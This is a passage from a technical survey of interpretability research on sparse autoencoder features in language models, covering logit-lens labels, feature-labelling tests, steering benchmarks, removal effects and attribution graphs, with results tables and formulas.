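The feature now makes "calm" more likely and "furious" and "angry" less likely, although the lens still ranks those two words highest. Bloom and Lin acknowledge this limit and suggest looking for features that matter mainly for tokens further ahead, or that affect the next token only through later layers. The lens may show nothing useful for either kind.

Early layers may also use different coordinates from late ones. If an early layer kept in the first coordinate what the last layer keeps in the second, the direction (2, 1) would mean (1, 2) in the last layer's coordinates, and "the" would be the top token. A variant called the tuned lens learns a separate conversion for each layer and applies it before the unembedding. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) used such conversions to check its analysis of how representations change across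 layers, and the findings stayed qualitatively similar. The change of coordinates therefore doesn't invalidate every comparison between layers, but it does seem to matter for token lists, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that labels based on the lens captured a feature's effect worse in early layers than in late ones. The Jacobian lens instead uses the model's own derivatives to estimate how later layers change a vector.

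A further complication is that GPT-2 uses the same matrix to look up the vectors of incoming tokens and to score outgoing ones. A direction that records which word the model has just read can therefore look like a direction that promotes that word when viewed through the lens. Bloom and Lin ran into this problem with a feature whose top tokens were girls' names. The feature fires on "Carol". It also fires on the second half of "Carole", which GPT-2 splits into "Car" and "ole", but not on "ole" by itself. The feature may be helping the model recognize a name it has already read, though Bloom and Lin say it is unclear exactly what is happening. One would expect the lens to show a list of names whether the feature recognizes names or promotes them.

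Even with a perfect lens, a readable list would only show which tokens the feature's direction points towards. Whether those tokens become more likely depends on how strongly the feature activates and on everything else in the residual stream, so researchers have to change the feature and measure the output to find out. Arad and colleagues did this to select features by their effect on the output, and steering worked two to three times better after they discarded features with little effect.

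### Testing both kinds of label

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the two approaches. To label a feature, they gave GPT-4o mini either passages that activate it, the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens from the logit lens, or the 20 tokens whose logits rose most and the 20 whose logits fell most when the feature was turned up. For the last method, they fixed the feature at a high strength on 32 random snippets of text and averaged the logit changes, which therefore include the effects of later layers that the logit lens ignores.

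They then tested each label against the feature's inputs and its outputs. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones. Each sentence's score was the feature's highest activation on any of its tokens. A label passed if the first five sentences had a higher average score than the neutral five.

For the output test, the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think" while the researchers fixed the feature at several strengths. They did the same with two randomly chosen features, adjusting the strengths so that each feature changed the model's predictions by a comparable amount. A judge model then read the label and all three sets of text and had to pick the set generated with the labeled feature, which random guessing would get right a third of the time.

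The features came from SAEs for Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-2 Small, with 40 per layer from each SAE. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested 2,560 ordinary neurons from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. The table gives the percentage of labels that passed the input test and then the output test, with margins of error of one to three points:

| Basis of the label | Gemma-2 residual stream | Gemma-2 feed-forward | Llama-3.1 residual stream | Llama-3.1 Instruct neurons |
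|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating passages | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| Logit lens | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| Measured logit changes | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| All three sources at once | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| All three labels joined | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

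Labels from activating passages did best among the single methods on the input test, as expected. On the output test they mostly did worst, and for features of Gemma's feed-forward blocks they barely beat guessing. The exception was the residual stream of Llama-3.1, where they scored 71.8% and logit lens labels scored 64.2%. Output-based labels made by measuring the logit changes scored 72.0% there, so the lens itself seems to lose some information for that model. In the other three columns, the lens and the measurements scored within about three points of each other on the output test, and the lens takes much less compute because it needs only a single matrix multiplication.

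Combining the sources helped, though no combination was best in every case. For Gemma-2, giving the explainer all three kinds of evidence raised both scores by about 5 to 10 points over the best single method. For Llama-3.1's residual stream, this improved only the input score, while joining the three finished labels improved only the output score. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that a longer label gives Gemini more chances to come up with an activating word, whereas a short label is easier for a judge to match with a text.

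The columns are hard to compare. SAE features are off most of the time, so a feature often won't fire on any of the ten sentences, and a tie at zero counts as a failure. Neurons nearly always have some activation, so even a useless label would pass about half the time. This difference probably explains part of the gap between 30.3% and 85.6%.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two labels for each of 100 Gemma-2 features, using only features whose labels had passed both tests. In 41%, the label from activating passages and the label from the lens meant much the same. In 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together. One such feature fires on competitive situations in business and promotes words about war, which fits phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who used it to monitor conversations for talk of war would get false alarms from business news, although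 both labels are accurate. Another feature fires on political events and promotes words for days, weeks and months. In a further 23%, the promoted tokens expressed a broader version of the idea in the passages, and in 13% there was no clear relation. The two labels might well agree less often among features whose labels fail the tests.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used the promoted and suppressed tokens to try to activate features that Neuronpedia lists as dead. They ran 1,600 prompts per feature, some written by Gemini to fit the output-based labels and others made by randomly combining those tokens. Of the dead features, 62% in the residual stream and 9.1% in the feed-forward blocks activated on at least one prompt. In most of these cases, a prompt with just one of the tokens after the start-of-text marker was enough. Many of these features therefore have some overlap between the tokens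 that activate them and the tokens they promote or suppress. But with so many prompts per feature, and with any activation counted however weak, these results aren't evidence that the features play much of a role in ordinary text.

Both tests have trouble distinguishing a concept from its vocabulary. In the output test, the judge would probably label a feature "anger" whether it makes a character behave angrily or only makes the word "furious" appear often. Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that methods based on tokens can only describe what tokens can express, and may struggle with features that track, for example, a word's position in the text.

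### Models that put a direction into words

Several groups in 2026 skipped both the passages and the token lists. They feed a feature's writing direction into a language model and train it to write the description. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, start with a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation. At one layer, they add the direction d to the activations for part of that prompt:

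new activation = old activation + α × (average size of the activations) × d / ‖d‖

The constant α sets the strength of the direction. The remaining layers process the altered activations, and the model writes a description without any other information about the feature. Meng and colleagues trained on 12,000 to 48,000 features per SAE, using labels from Neuronpedia that another model had judged to be good.

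The largest version, which uses the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, agreed with Neuronpedia's label for 56% of unseen features with high-quality labels. Agreement was 80.5% for features near the start of the dictionary, which tend to be the most widely useful in these Matryoshka-style SAEs. For a one-billion-parameter model, agreement was below 7% at a late layer. Agreement generally fell in later layers, where fewer layers remain to turn the direction into words.

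The verbalizer isn't given the activating passages, yet it can often reproduce a label that came from them, so a feature's writing direction must carry considerable information about what activates it. The verbalizer's training labels are themselves descriptions of activating text, although Meng and colleagues present their method as a way to get beyond superficial descriptions of that kind. If Neuronpedia labels a detector for the word "furious" as an anger feature, the verbalizer learns to make the same mistake. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with these labels doesn't establish that a description is correct.

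The explainer trained by He and colleagues also starts from Neuronpedia's labels, but it then proposes several descriptions for each new feature. Another model writes texts to fit each description, and the description's score is the feature's highest activation on any of those texts. Training favours descriptions with high scores over plausible ones with lower scores. Although training rewarded only activation, the resulting labels also beat all the others on Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test in five of six combinations of model and layer. On one layer of Gemma-2-9B, for example, they scored 71%, compared with 63% for labels by GPT-5 or Claude.

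This reward can favor lists of words over descriptions of concepts. A description scores well if it leads to one strongly activating text, and the surest way to get one is to list the words that activate the feature. The winning description of the Dart feature names the language, a library, a file and three programming terms. That may be accurate, but the method would not score "rage at a betrayal" above a list of angry words if both activated the feature equally strongly.

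Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a pair of models at Anthropic. An activation verbalizer turns a whole activation into text, and an activation reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that the text is tested this way because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so there is no correct explanation to compare it with. If the reconstruction is close, the text must have carried much of the information. But *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the explanations also include verifiably false claims about the text the model was reading, and that further training doesn't make these claims rarer.

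The method handles complete activations, but in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) tried giving a verbalizer on Neuronpedia the writing directions of SAE features instead. For some features, the verbalizer produced sensible descriptions that matched the top activating passages. Lin and Chanin call the experiment very unscientific and say they have no idea why it sometimes works.

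Lin and Chanin also used the reconstructor to test ordinary labels. It turned each label into a vector, which almost always matched the feature's direction very poorly. They suspect a conceptual error in their approach, perhaps because the vector first has to be moved closer to the model's real activations. The reconstructor has learned to rebuild whole activations, and a feature's direction is only one component of an activation. Comparing the label's wording with the verbalizer's description worked somewhat better, but this only measures whether the two descriptions agree, and both could be wrong about the feature.

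## Changing a feature and measuring the output

A feature that mainly promotes certain tokens should make them more likely in almost any context. Arad and colleagues found many features that promote a fixed list of tokens when turned up. But when Hoang and colleagues removed features in many different contexts, they found very few whose removal had the same effect each time.

### Scoring a feature by its tokens

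The input and output scores of Arad and colleagues both use the same list ℓ, the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for a feature's writing direction. For the input score, they take 20 to 100 passages from Neuronpedia in which the feature fires strongly. The token where it fires most in each passage goes into a set T:

input score = number of tokens in T that are also in ℓ / number of tokens in T

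The output score requires an intervention. The model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and the researchers raise the feature's strength:

new strength = old strength + s × a_max

Here a_max is the strength of the most active feature at that point, and s is 10. They then find the token in ℓ that the model ranks highest and calculate

P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

output score = P with the intervention − P without it

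The rank has little effect on the score in practice. In a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, even the token in 1,000th place gets a rank factor of 0.996, so the score is close to the probability of the best token. A feature that gives "hair" a probability of 0.8 scores about 0.8. But a feature that splits all the probability evenly among 20 words for anger scores only 0.05, although the model is certain to write one of them. The score therefore works best for features with one dominant word.

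Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer, for a total of 2,600 in Gemma 2 2B and 4,200 in Gemma 2 9B. In the first half of each model's layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. In the layers between, both scores were low. The "primary" feature described earlier comes from layer 8 and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. The "hair" feature comes from layer 22 and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

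The layer pattern suggests that early features mostly record the input and late ones mostly influence the output. The middle layers are harder to interpret because both scores depend on ℓ. A feature that tracked anger in Keeman's college-fund scene would score low on both if its writing direction gave no clear list of words, but so would a feature with no recognizable role. Low scores in the middle layers therefore don't show whether the features there encode abstract concepts.

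A few features have both high input scores and high output scores, and some of these seem to be input features for which steering happens to produce a token on their lens list. For one feature in layer 18 of the smaller model, the lens's top token is "contact", and steering makes the model write "lenses" repeatedly, as though it had just read "contact". "Lenses" is further down the feature's list, which probably explains its output score of 0.215. Features with an input score of at least 0.1 tended to produce words that often occur next to their top lens token, though Arad and colleagues could check this for only 100 to 200 pairs of tokens per model.

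Other examples fit both the view that a feature encodes a concept and the view that it promotes related words. One feature in layer 19 has "crime", "corruption" and "violence" among its top tokens. When Arad and colleagues amplified it after the words "Then the man said:", the model wrote a sentence about committing murder and having the crime on one's conscience. The sentence contains the word "crime" and is also about crime.

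To test whether the output score predicts steering, they generated 20 tokens after each of 50 neutral openings and counted how many came from the feature's list ℓ. The average across all features was 0.5 to 0.6 per text. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4, while discarding the same number of features at random made no real difference. However, the score and the test are both based on the tokens in ℓ, so the result mainly confirms that a feature that promotes those tokens after "In my experience," also does so after other openings.

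### Steering towards a named concept

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, is a more independent test because it starts from a concept's name. The model follows an instruction while researchers steer it towards the concept. A judge model then rates the text from 0 to 2 for containing the concept, for fluency and for following the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

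score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/fluency + 1/instruction)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but one rating of 0 makes the score 0. A page that only repeats "angry" would therefore score 0, however clearly it contains the concept.

Arad and colleagues used 500 pairs of concepts and features at each of two layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They compared their results with the published scores of several other methods. Three of these methods train on texts that contain the concept: LoRA adds small trainable matrices to the model's weights, LoReFT learns an edit to the activations, and ReFT-r1 jointly learns to detect the concept and steer towards it.

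| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (AxBench) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (AxBench) | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 (AxBench) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA (AxBench) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE features with output score ≥ 0.1 (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference of means (AxBench) | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, no filter (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features (AxBench) | 0.191 | 0.140 |

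Arad and colleagues say filtering raises scores twofold to threefold. That holds against AxBench's published SAE scores, where the ratios are 2.9 and 3.4. Against their own unfiltered runs, filtering multiplied the score by only 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. They also say the filtered score at layer 20 is 90.7% of the best method's. That figure matches a comparison with LoRA, which scored 0.602, but ReFT-r1 scored higher, and the filtered score is 87% of ReFT-r1's.

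Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered scores were higher than AxBench's because they drew different instructions or because judge models are unstable. The procedures may also differ in two ways, judging by how *Steering LLMs?* describes AxBench. AxBench used one steering strength for all features, whereas Arad and colleagues chose one for each concept. AxBench also combined the three ratings for each text, whereas Arad and colleagues averaged each rating over five texts before combining them. If one text is rated 2, 2, 0 and another 0, 2, 2, both get zero when scored separately. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 2 and 1, and a score of 1.2.

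The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose feature fails the filter, so they don't help someone who needs one of those concepts. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, measured the steering score at every level of coverage, from keeping a few pairs to keeping all of them. They used 500 AxBench pairs from layer 20 of the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Measured by the area under the curve of score against coverage, their own filter did 30.5% better than the output score and 23.2% better than no filter, which implies that the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter. This suggests that the output score is not a reliable ranking in every setting, though it doesn't contradict the improvement that Arad and colleagues found with a strict threshold on a larger model.

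Liu and colleagues' filter relies on separate descriptions of what activates a feature and what it promotes. An AI agent writes both descriptions, tests them on the feature and revises them. Both descriptions passed the tests for 215 features of Gemma-2-2B, and they differed in meaning in 70.7% of these cases. Usually they were related. For example, one feature fires on tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai, and another fires on text about eligibility and promotes "apply" and "file". In 7% of cases the descriptions had no clear connection, as with a feature that fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

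A feature labelled "tourism" could therefore be a good detector of tourism and still get a low AxBench score, because the judge looks for tourism in a text full of place names. Better labels might then help as much as better features, and *Steering LLMs?* offers some evidence for this. It labels features with the tags people put on their Stack Exchange posts. A feature gets the tag "baseball" if it fires on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag and on few tokens elsewhere. Steering with the 50 best matches per forum produced the result mentioned earlier, which was close to fine-tuning but below prompting.

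Filtering by output score improved on this only modestly. This result goes against Arad and colleagues' conclusion that the texts that activate a feature are weak evidence of how well it will steer. Both findings can hold if the difference comes from how the activations are summarized. A feature that fires throughout a post about baseball may match the topic well and still have an input score near zero, because the tokens that activate it most aren't on its lens list.

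Some of the gain may come from easier labels. Prompting also scored higher with Stack Exchange tags than with Neuronpedia labels, perhaps because "baseball" is easier to write about than many automatic descriptions. But on the concept rating alone, the gap between steering and prompting mostly closed, which easier labels wouldn't explain by themselves.

### Why activations don't determine effects

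Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show mathematically why a feature's activations on ordinary text generally aren't enough to determine what changing the feature will do. In one of their examples, two numbers in the activations are always equal on ordinary text, but only the second affects the output. The output rises by 1 whenever the first number does, so the first looks important, but changing it alone has no effect on the output. More text won't reveal this, because the two numbers differ only when someone intervenes.

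A researcher with access to the model's weights can do better by calculating the gradient, which gives the rate at which an output changes as each number in the activations changes:

predicted effect = average over prompts of (change made to the activations) · (gradient of the output)

Guo and colleagues compared this gradient-based prediction with one from a linear regression on activations. They tested GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B on tasks such as naming capitals, completing copied sequences and adding numbers, and measured the log-probability of the correct answer. When they removed one feature at a time, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of the cases where that probability changed, compared with 17% to 35% for the regression.

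The regression uses only the last token position, so it predicts no effect for the many selected features that fire only earlier in the prompt. These predictions are scored as wrong. A regression that averaged over positions fixed most of this problem but still overestimated the effects.

Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature ranked first on a statistical measure of importance barely changed this probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

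Testing features one at a time can also miss effects that several features share. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steered Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B with groups of features chosen by four statistical scores. Adding more high-scoring features helped only up to a point. When they replaced the lower half of the top 100 with random picks from the features ranked 50th to 150th, some of the new groups steered better than the original. They suspect that an SAE often splits a concept into several similar features, only some of which get high scores. Adding similar features to the selection usually raised success rates by one or two percentage points, and by 4.5 in the best case. An "anger" feature that has a weak effect on its own could therefore be part of a direction that has a much stronger effect.

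### The same feature in many contexts

An output score comes from a single prompt, so it can't show whether a feature has the same effect elsewhere. Hoang and colleagues measured this with what they call the removal effect. They encode an activation with the SAE, set one feature's strength to zero, decode the result and run the remaining layers:

removal effect = logits without the feature − logits with the feature

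Both sets of logits are computed from the SAE's reconstruction, so reconstruction errors don't count as part of the effect. At the point of removal, the change is always −strength × writing direction, so only its size can differ between prompts. The later layers then process this change along with everything else in the context, so the resulting change in the logits may point in a different direction for each prompt.

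Repeating the removal in up to 64 contexts gives a set of logit changes, each a vector with one number per token in the vocabulary. To check whether these vectors share a single direction, Hoang and colleagues average the cosine similarity over all pairs. A feature that always lowers the same logits in the same proportions scores 1. If removing a copying feature lowers only the "apple" logit in one prompt and only the "car" logit in another, the two changes are perpendicular and their similarity is 0.

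If they find no single direction, they test for two opposite directions, several clusters, or a space of a few dimensions that contains nearly all the effects. They call a cloud diffuse if it has none of these structures and spreads over many dimensions, and undefined if it doesn't meet the criteria for any category.

They expected different results for the two roles described earlier, which they call value-like (carrying stored facts) and pointer-like (supporting operations such as copying). They found value-like candidates by searching for the features needed to make the model place Paris in Japan, the same kind of edit that Korznikov and colleagues used. Pointer-like candidates had to be active on at least 90% of a task's prompts and, in at least 90% of its prompt families, on at least 90% of the queries. The tasks were copying from a random sequence, matching random words to labels, applying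 made-up rules and translating words from examples.

Removing the pointer-like features reduced accuracy more than removing control features with similar activity did in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, though the drop from removing the pointer-like features ranged from 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. In the TopK SAE, removing the nine pointer-like features for the labelling task reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine control features left it at 93.6% on average.

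Their effects were nevertheless far from uniform. Of 239 pointer-like selections, 159 had an undefined geometry, 74 had a diffuse one, three had effects in a few dimensions, and three had a single direction. A feature counts once for each task it was selected for, so there are fewer than 239 separate features. The total also includes 57 selections from the translation task, which mixes an operation with stored knowledge.

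Value-like features had more structure, at least among those with the required eight usable contexts:

| Value-like features | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 12,900 | 2,828 | 3,654 |
| With enough contexts | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
| Few dimensions | 1,078 (14.0%) | 424 (36.3%) | 530 (30.3%) |
| Single direction | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Opposite directions or clusters | 12 | 11 | 3 |
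| Diffuse | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| Undefined | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |

If a feature only promoted "angry" and "furious", removing it should lower those two logits every time. Hardly any features behaved this way. An effect that varies along a few dimensions across prompts could come from a concept that matters differently in different contexts. Removing a feature for France, for example, might favour "Japan" in one prompt and "Spanish" in another. The effect could equally come from a few associated words that the model uses in different places.

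The measure is also strict, because it compares changes across the whole vocabulary. Suppose removing a feature always lowers the logit for "angry" by 2 and also shifts each of 250,000 logits up or down by 0.02, in a random pattern that differs between prompts. The small shifts have a combined length of 0.02 × √250,000 = 10, so the similarity between the effects on two prompts is about 4 / (4 + 100), or 0.04. A feature could therefore promote "angry" reliably even though its effects form a diffuse cloud.

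The contrast between the two groups comes partly from how they were selected. Pointer-like features had to be active on prompts with many different answers, which makes a constant effect on the answer's logit unlikely. All the SAEs also come from layer 12 of one model, Gemma-2-2B, just before the halfway point of its 26 layers. Arad and colleagues found few output features at that depth, and a late layer might well contain more single directions.

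### Strong steering and the normal range

Removing a feature changes an activation by no more than the feature was already contributing, but steering can change it by much more. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that a steering vector often has to be at least as large as the activation it changes.

This affects everything else in the residual stream, because models such as Gemma and Llama rescale the stream to a standard size before each attention or feed-forward block reads it. If a steering vector is perpendicular to the stream and r times its size, rescaling shrinks the original content to

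1 / √(1 + r²)

of its usual size. That is 71% for r = 1, 32% for r = 3 and 10% for r = 10. A strong push therefore adds the feature and also weakens what the model has computed about the prompt. This may be why the model in the "hair" example ended up repeating one word.

Guo and colleagues found that their gradient predictions nearly always had the right sign when they scaled the push to a feature's highest recorded activation. At five times that amount, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half in most cases. The intervention behind the output score adds ten times the strength of the most active feature, which may well be in the range where the actual effect departs from the prediction. If so, a high score is good evidence that a feature can force its words into the output, but weaker evidence that it promotes them in ordinary text.

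Text quality also falls as steering gets stronger. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all 313 responses passed a coherence test at strength 1, compared with 63 at strength 3 and 4 at strength 5. That experiment steered with differences of means in many layers at once, so these numbers don't apply to steering a single SAE feature. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that coherence in Qwen2.5-7B fell earlier and more steeply when researchers amplified a character trait than when they suppressed it. Scores on tests of knowledge and fluency did not predict the decline, so a steered model may score well on standard benchmarks and still write incoherent answers.

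A common explanation is that normal activations occupy only a small, curved part of the space, called the activation manifold. Later layers have learned to process activations from that region and may handle others badly. *Why Steering Works* (2026) bases a mathematical account of steering on this explanation. Because the account assumes that stronger steering moves activations further from the manifold and makes later layers less reliable, it isn't independent evidence that this happens.

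*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tests the idea more directly, with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. If the activations for the seven days formed a circle, a straight line from one day to another would pass through the inside of the circle, where no day's activation lies. Steering along a curve fitted to real activations kept the model's answers close to its normal patterns of output, while steering in a straight line moved them far from those patterns. Adding a multiple of one feature's direction always steers in a straight line, so an odd result may come from the path rather than from what the feature encodes.

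Researchers can also try to repair an activation after steering it. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* trains a diffusion model on a language model's activations, then uses it to move steered activations back towards normal ones while keeping their meaning. The paper applies this method to SAE steering in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The aim is to make the concept appear more strongly in the output for the same loss of fluency. If such a correction worked on an "anger" direction, it would help separate the direction's own effect from the damage caused by strong steering.

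In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) found a related problem with using an SAE to interpret a steering vector. They made a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, by subtracting average activations in Gemma 2 2B. When they passed it through an SAE, the strongest feature had a value of 95.04. A vector of zeros gave that feature a value of 89.06 and shared most of the other top features. The steering vector was much smaller than a normal activation, so the encoder's learned constants determined most of the result.

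Enlarging the vector doesn't solve this. Normal activations contain large components that are present in every text, and the encoder's constants cancel them. Subtracting one set of activations from another removes those components, but the encoder still corrects for them. An SAE also can't give a feature a negative strength, which 51.2% of the features active on the contrasting prompts would need because they fired more strongly on the non-corrigible side. Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the two sets of activations separately and then subtracting the feature strengths. The encoder would then receive only normal activations, and an "anger" vector could have negative strengths for features that were stronger in the calm texts.

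## Tracing concepts between the prompt and the next word

Turning up an "anger" feature can make a model write "furious" in two ways. The feature may raise the logit of "furious" directly, or it may feed into other features that compute what an angry person would say, one of which then raises that logit. The output looks the same in both cases, so researchers have to trace the intermediate steps to tell them apart. On some prompts, they have found features for something like "Texas" and separate features that promote the answer "Austin".

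### Attribution graphs

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They replaced the model's feed-forward blocks with a cross-layer transcoder that has 30 million features, and for each prompt they built an attribution graph, which shows the effects between features. The transcoder doesn't reproduce the blocks exactly, so on each prompt they added the difference back as an error term, which they couldn't interpret. They also copied the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier one, and held them fixed.

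With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on a later one is a simple product:

effect = strength of the earlier feature × change in the later feature's input per unit of strength

If a "Texas" feature has strength 4 and each unit of strength adds 0.5 to the input of a "say Austin" feature, its effect on that input is 2. Each arrow in the graph represents one such effect. Lindsey and colleagues delete the features and arrows that contribute little to the output, then group by hand the remaining features that have related meanings and play similar roles.

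The graph describes the transcoder-based copy, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. It also can't show why the model attends to particular tokens, which seems to have mattered for a key step in the team's antonym graph. Lindsey and colleagues say they get satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they present are the successes.

### From Dallas to Austin

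Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model outputs "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that it uses both a memorized link between the two cities and an intermediate step that identifies the state as Texas. Alongside the direct link, the graph has a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to activate "say Austin". The "capital" features also activate a "say a capital" group, which supports "say Austin" too.

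To test this path, the researchers inhibited each group of features in Claude itself by setting it to a negative multiple of its original strength. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model wrote something that wasn't a capital.

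Some of these results are weak evidence. The method fixes activations up to a chosen layer at their altered values, so effects on features before that layer match the graph's direct effects by construction. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's answer.

A swap gives the clearest evidence about what the "Texas" features encode. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and noted which "California" features became active. When they inhibited the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". Neither prompt names a state, so the features can't be detectors for the words "Texas" and "California". If the main function of the "California" features were to promote that word, one would expect the model to write "California". Later features seem to use the state features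 as information about which state the question concerns. The swap doesn't establish a concept in the strict sense, though, because a representation that worked only in English questions about capitals would also pass this test.

A feature can also promote a token and supply an intermediate result at the same time. The model correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. Its features for 4 + 5 promote "9" as the output by default, but when the context indicates another step, they also activate features that use 9 as an intermediate result. Amplifying one of the 4 + 5 features on a neutral prompt might well reveal only that it promotes "9".

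Another feature responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. It fires on 36 + 59, but also in tables of astronomical measurements and in citations of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the model predicts the year of volume 36 by adding 36 to 1959, which gives 1995. Suppressing the feature has only a weak direct effect on the predicted year, but it changes the prediction through later features. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998. The logit lens measures only the direct effect, so it would probably miss most of what this feature does.

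### A rhyme chosen before the line

After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to wait until the end of the line to choose a word that rhymed and made sense. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated the "rabbit" and "habit" features, and the "rabbit" features later promoted that word at the end of the line.

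The interventions supported this account. Suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" while activating a "green" feature from another poem changed the final word only when the researchers intervened at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the middle of the line so that it led up to "habit". In 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with the injected word, "rabbit" or "green", 70% of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

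"Rabbit" and "habit" have little in common except their sound, so the planning features must at least partly represent words. But they don't simply promote the next token, which at the line break is "His". A feature can therefore encode a particular word well before making the model write it. One of the published examples suggests the features also carry some meaning. After a first line about clouds and rain, injecting "rabbit" produced a line that ended with "a timid hare".

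### Heads that copy tokens and heads that copy meanings

Each attention layer has many heads, each with its own attention pattern. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that some heads copy single tokens while others copy whole words or names. Researchers already knew about the first kind, called induction heads. Suppose a text contains "waxwing", split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", and "w" appears again later. An induction head attends to the earlier "ax" and promotes it as the next token. Copying single tokens doesn't explain how a model translates the French "pommes de terre" as "potatoes", which has a different number of tokens.

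To find heads that carry more than one token, Feucht and colleagues built prompts in which a string of random tokens and a name appear once and then start to repeat. In a second version, they replaced the first half with other random tokens, which left nothing to copy. They then patched the output of one head at a time from the first version into the second, at the position just before the repeated name. This gave two scores:

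concept copying score = average increase in the probability of the name's second token

token copying score = average increase in the probability of the next token, with random tokens in place of the name

In the waxwing example, the head acts one position before "w". A head that copied only the next token would make "w" more likely but not "ax". If "ax" becomes more likely one position later, the head has probably copied more of the word than "w". As a check, the researchers measured the same effect for the second of several random tokens, and the largest increases were at most a third as large.

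In four open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, attention heads' token scores and concept scores were uncorrelated, and few heads ranked near the top on both. Heads with high token scores tend to attend to the next token, while those with high concept scores tend to attend to the end of the word, where models usually gather information about it.

The concept score by itself can't separate a meaning from a spelling. A head that carried the letters of "waxwing" would do as well as one that carried the idea of the bird. Feucht and colleagues therefore gave the models a list of ten words and had them produce a second list, such as the English translations. They ablated the highest-scoring heads by replacing their outputs with averages over unrelated text. In Llama-2-7b, the results were:

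| Task | Concept-copying heads ablated | Token-copying heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Model can still do the task |
| Copying random tokens | No effect | Copying fails |
| Copying English words | No effect | No effect |

The model can still copy English words after either ablation because it can copy them by either route. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but the effect of ablating token-copying heads in Pythia-6.9b was less clear. The separation was weaker but still present when every word was a single token, so the difference between long and short words doesn't fully explain the results.

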